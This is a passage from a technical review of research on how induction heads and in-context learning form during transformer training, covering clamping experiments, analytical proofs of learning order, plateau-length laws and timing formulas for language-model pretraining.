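Reddy calls the slow phase an "intrinsic curriculum" because the network first learns an easy part of the task, which prepares it for the hard part, without anyone setting that order. He suggests that such a curriculum may be necessary to get through the region where the loss slopes only gently, before the steep drop. As a parallel, he cites experiments by Shivam Garg and colleagues, who trained transformers reliably on complex in-context tasks by starting with easier versions.

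Reddy also speculates that the same thing happens on a larger scale in language models, with simple in-context skills helping them learn more complex ones in a cascade. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the order. It tracked performance on 91 simple tasks during the training of open language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task reached a fixed accuracy no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it did so before one of them, and in 3 before both. Copying was the first skill to appear.

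A cascade would produce this order, but a combined task is usually harder than its parts, so it would tend to come later even if the parts did nothing to speed it up. Liu and colleagues also looked at snapshots about 20 billion tokens apart. Olsson and colleagues had seen induction heads form within the first 5 billion tokens, so the gap is too wide to show what leads up to induction heads.

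## Later proofs, interventions and language-model measurements

Reddy's progress measures show which parts of the full network change at the same time, but not which changes cause the others. He intervened only in the reduced model, for instance by fixing β₂ at zero. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues called such measures correlational and instead intervened in a transformer throughout its training.

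### Fixing parts of the circuit

Each of their training sequences had two Omniglot characters with labels, followed by a query. They reassigned the labels in every sequence, so the network could not succeed by memorising them. The network had two attention layers, with eight heads in the second, and no separate classifier. At first it gave the two labels in the context equal probability, so its accuracy stayed at about 50 percent before jumping to nearly 100 percent. Reddy saw the same guessing among the context's labels in his slow phase.

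Their method, "clamping", holds part of the network's internal activity at the values a finished circuit would produce throughout training, while the rest of the network trains as usual. In a simplified version of their toy example, training has to bring the product of three numbers a, b and c to 1, with the loss ½(1 − abc)². The slope in a is −bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.1, the slope is only about −0.01, so the loss stays on a plateau before falling rapidly. If b and c are already 1, the slope is −0.9, and a improves smoothly from the start. A plateau that remains after clamping therefore suggests that at least two of the unclamped parts depend on each other.

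Singh and colleagues applied this to a network with a single active head in the second layer:

| Held fixed | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying the label | Plateau, then a fall over about 75,000 iterations |
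| Copying the label | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying the label | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| The first layer and matching | Copying the label | Smooth |

They concluded that three interacting parts cause the jump: attending to the previous token and copying it in the first layer, matching in the second layer, and copying the label to the output. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two and had often treated label copying as easy.

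These parts closely resemble Reddy's three, although Singh and colleagues describe them as different. β₁ belongs to the first layer and α to the matching, while ξ, like label copying, determines how well the network turns an attended label into an answer. The main difference is in the first layer, where perfect attention to the previous token had little effect until the network also received the copied content. Reddy's reduced models could not show this because he had built that copying step in.

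More classes slowed the matching but not the label copying, more labels slowed the label copying but not the matching, and both delayed the jump. In Reddy's experiments more classes favoured in-context learning, but there they also slowed memorisation, which was impossible here. The effect of labels is harder to reconcile with his formula, where a larger L makes the initial slope in ξ slightly steeper. A likely reason is that ξ represents all labels at once, whereas a real network has to learn to output each label and sees each one less often when there are more of them.

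A model with one head per layer also cannot show redundancy between heads. In Singh and colleagues' full network, all eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour. The strongest could solve the task alone with 98 percent accuracy, but the other seven together did about as well without it. When they trained networks with only one of these heads active, each head learned the task, but later than the full network did. Extra heads therefore speed up learning even if the finished network can do without them. A head removed after training can look unimportant because other heads compensate for its loss.

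### A proof with three parameters

Clamping shows that the parts interact, but does not predict how long each takes to learn. Muşat and colleagues calculated these times for a simplified transformer. Each context contains N newly drawn pairs of random vectors, each pair made up of an item and its label, and the query is a copy of one of the items. The network has to output the matching label vector itself, and the loss is the squared distance between its output and that label.

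The network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that 19 numbers describe all of them throughout training, whatever the size of the network. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that each step uses the gradient averaged over all possible data, and that rotating the items, labels or position vectors does not change their distribution. These rotations then do not change the average gradient either, so weights that start at zero always stay within the few simple patterns that every rotation leaves unchanged.

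In Muşat and colleagues' experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large. When they trained these three alone, the induction head formed in nearly the same way and slightly sooner. They therefore observed, but did not prove, that three numbers are enough. They match the three exactly to Reddy's β₁, α and ξ.

They then proved how the three develop, under stronger assumptions:

- Only these three numbers can change, and all start at zero.
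- Training follows the slope continuously, not in separate steps.
- All items, labels and position vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another.
- The query always matches the last pair in the context.

If a number counts as learned once it passes ½, ξ is learned first, after a time of order N. Next come α and then β₁, both after times of order N². For long contexts, doubling N therefore makes the whole process take about four times as long.

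This order follows from how untrained attention behaves. The second layer at first returns the average of all 2N + 1 tokens, which contains the correct label with a weight of 1/(2N + 1). A small multiple of this average is closer to the right answer than zero is, so ξ grows. Next, α can grow because the untrained first layer leaves a faint trace of each item in the item's label. Each layer dilutes this signal by a factor of about N, which gives the N². Once α and ξ have grown, the slope in β₁ is steep, so the last step is quick.

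The early gain has a different source in Reddy's task, where the network rules out labels that are not in the context. That gain disappears when L = N. The task of Muşat and colleagues has no fixed set of labels to rule out, and averaging the context always helps. Their proof supports Reddy's three nested steps and their order, but does not test his explanation of the failures at L = N.

### The length of the plateau and two thresholds

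*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, a Markov-chain study by Gibson, Cui and Reddy, also predicts how long the plateau lasts. Two weak regularities tilt the loss towards the induction head. The first is a chain's tendency to return to the state it has just left, and the second determines the length of the plateau.

The second regularity favours matching. Suppose state B often follows state A. Before training, the first layer gives each position an average of all the states so far. At positions holding B, this average contains slightly more A than usual, because an A has often just occurred. So if the current state is A, attending to positions whose average contains more A leads to B more often than chance. The excess at position i is proportional to 1/i, so its sum over the sequence is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is roughly log N. Uniform attention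 divides this sum by N, so the time to the jump should grow as N/log N.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy confirmed this law in their reduced model and in a two-layer transformer that lacked one of the usual feedforward blocks, when both predicted only the state after the full sequence. If the network predicts every state in the sequence, as language models do, the theory gives 2N/(log N)² instead. The laws hold for plain gradient descent and a simple position encoding, but more elaborate optimisers and position encodings introduce effects the theory does not cover.

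The same study tested the race between memorisation and in-context learning more directly than Reddy had. The researchers trained networks on K fixed chains. The networks memorised the chains when K was below about 94 and formed an induction head when K was above that. Near the threshold, some runs formed the head early and others never did. The researchers then slowed the formation of the induction head by reducing the gradient for attention to the previous state. The threshold roughly doubled, which limited capacity cannot explain because the architecture, and therefore the capacity, was unchanged. They also sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing, and the threshold rose about tenfold. This second result is harder to interpret because the change also gives the network information it would otherwise have to work out.

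Although speed seems to decide whether an induction head forms, capacity affects whether in-context learning lasts. With more than 94 chains, the network could still switch to memorisation later, but the delay grew in proportion to 1/(K₂ − K)², where K is the number of chains and K₂ is about 7,000. By this formula, the delay is 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. Above K₂, the network should never switch. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the stored chains lowered the corresponding threshold tenfold. The value of K₂ is an extrapolation, and an estimate from the share of chains memorised gave a figure nearer 5,000.

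### Predicting induction heads in language models

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the timing on ordinary text. They trained small language models with different batch sizes (the number of text sequences per update) and context lengths. They added six models from the open Pythia family, for a total of 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they located the point where attention to the token after an earlier copy began to rise sharply. A simple formula describes the results:

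updates ≈ e^13.26 / (batch^0.37 × context^0.62)

Model size had no significant effect (p = 0.97). The correlation between predicted and observed emergence was 0.986 when measured in tokens instead of updates. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because batch size and context length enter both the prediction and the token count. In a stricter test on models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77 to 93 percent of the variance in the number of updates before emergence.

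For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 573,800 / (2.79 × 73.5), or about 2,800 updates. The observed average over three runs was about 3,200. The other contexts tested repeatedly at this batch size show the trend:

| Context length | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
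| 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |

Longer contexts reduce the number of updates but increase the number of tokens. The last doubling of context length saved far fewer updates than the formula predicted, so the formula may fail for long contexts.

The formula also predicts only when the change starts. For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context length of 2,048, it predicts a start at about 0.8 billion tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) finds the induction circuit at its final size by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, and by 20 to 23 billion in two other models of similar size. The paper relies on widely spaced snapshots, so the circuits may have been complete earlier.

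Repeated word pairs affect whether an induction head forms and how strong it becomes. When Aoyama and colleagues changed the share of text passages with a repeated pair but kept the batch and context the same, the strength of the heads changed, but the time at which they emerged did not change significantly. They then generated artificial text, controlling how often a token recurs ("frequency") and how often the same token follows it again ("reliability"). Heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. Copying must therefore be right often enough for a head to form. Reddy's task could not show this effect of reliability because an item of the query's class in the context always carries the correct label.

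The sudden change does not seem to require special data at the moment it happens. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads in language models to the training samples that contributed most to them. These samples occurred evenly throughout training, even though the heads emerged abruptly. When the researchers moved influential samples from earlier or later stages into the period of the jump, those samples also promoted the heads more than random ones did. This fits Reddy's picture of slow progress towards a steep drop, but also any other mechanism in which progress builds up before it becomes visible.

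### Why longer contexts have opposite effects

The timing laws disagree about context length, even in direction:

| Study | Task | Time to in-context learning | Effect of doubling the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy | Labelling, one attention layer | N | 2 times as long |
| Muşat and colleagues | Labelling, two attention layers | N² | 4 times as long |
| Gibson, Cui and Reddy | Markov chains, one prediction per sequence | N/log N | 1.8 times as long at N = 1,024 |
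| Aoyama and colleagues | English text | context^−0.62 in updates, context^0.38 in tokens | 0.65 times the updates, 1.3 times the tokens |

The differences between the artificial tasks probably come from how much the context dilutes the useful signal. In both labelling tasks, only one pair matches the query, and each added pair is a distraction. Nguyen and Reddy's network dilutes the match in one layer, while Muşat and colleagues' network dilutes it in two. In a Markov chain with ten states, the current state recurs many times, so a longer sequence also contains more matches, which partly offset the dilution.

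A longer passage of text contains more repeated pairs, and a language model learns from its prediction of every token, not just one answer at the end, so each update contains more evidence in favour of copying. This explanation is an inference, but Aoyama and colleagues offer a similar one. They suggest that a longer context provides more tokens per update and more repetition but also makes the right token harder to find, and that the benefits outweigh this difficulty until they level off. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), where the task is to recall one item from a list, longer contexts delayed learning, as expected if they only made the right item harder to find.

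More tokens per update cannot fully explain why longer contexts help, because doubling the batch would then help as much as doubling the context. The exponents are 0.37 for batch size and 0.62 for context length. Changing repetition directly had no clear effect on timing, although repetition is the obvious candidate for the difference. No experiment has separated the three effects in text.

### Heads that encode the task

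Induction heads may also explain less of in-context learning in language models than Reddy's task suggests. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. If a prompt lists words with their opposites, function vector heads represent something like "give the opposite". Adding their output to a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

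Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each prompt had ten examples and a query whose answer did not appear in the prompt. To disable a head, they replaced its output with the average of that output. Since some heads behave partly like both types, they left the strongest function vector heads intact when disabling induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads reduced it greatly. In the smallest model, disabling either type had about the same effect.

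The choice of measure explains much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues, who compared the loss late in a text with the loss early in it. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In Reddy's task, the network can always copy the answer, a label, from the context, so his model describes how a network learns to find and copy an answer, but not how it learns to infer a task and produce an answer that isn't in the context.

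The two abilities may still be connected. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared suddenly at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found none that changed in the opposite direction. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also finds that function vector heads emerge later, and that models rely more on induction heads if they reuse the same layers repeatedly or gain copies of existing layers during training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help the more complex function vector heads to form. To test this, researchers would have to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still develop.
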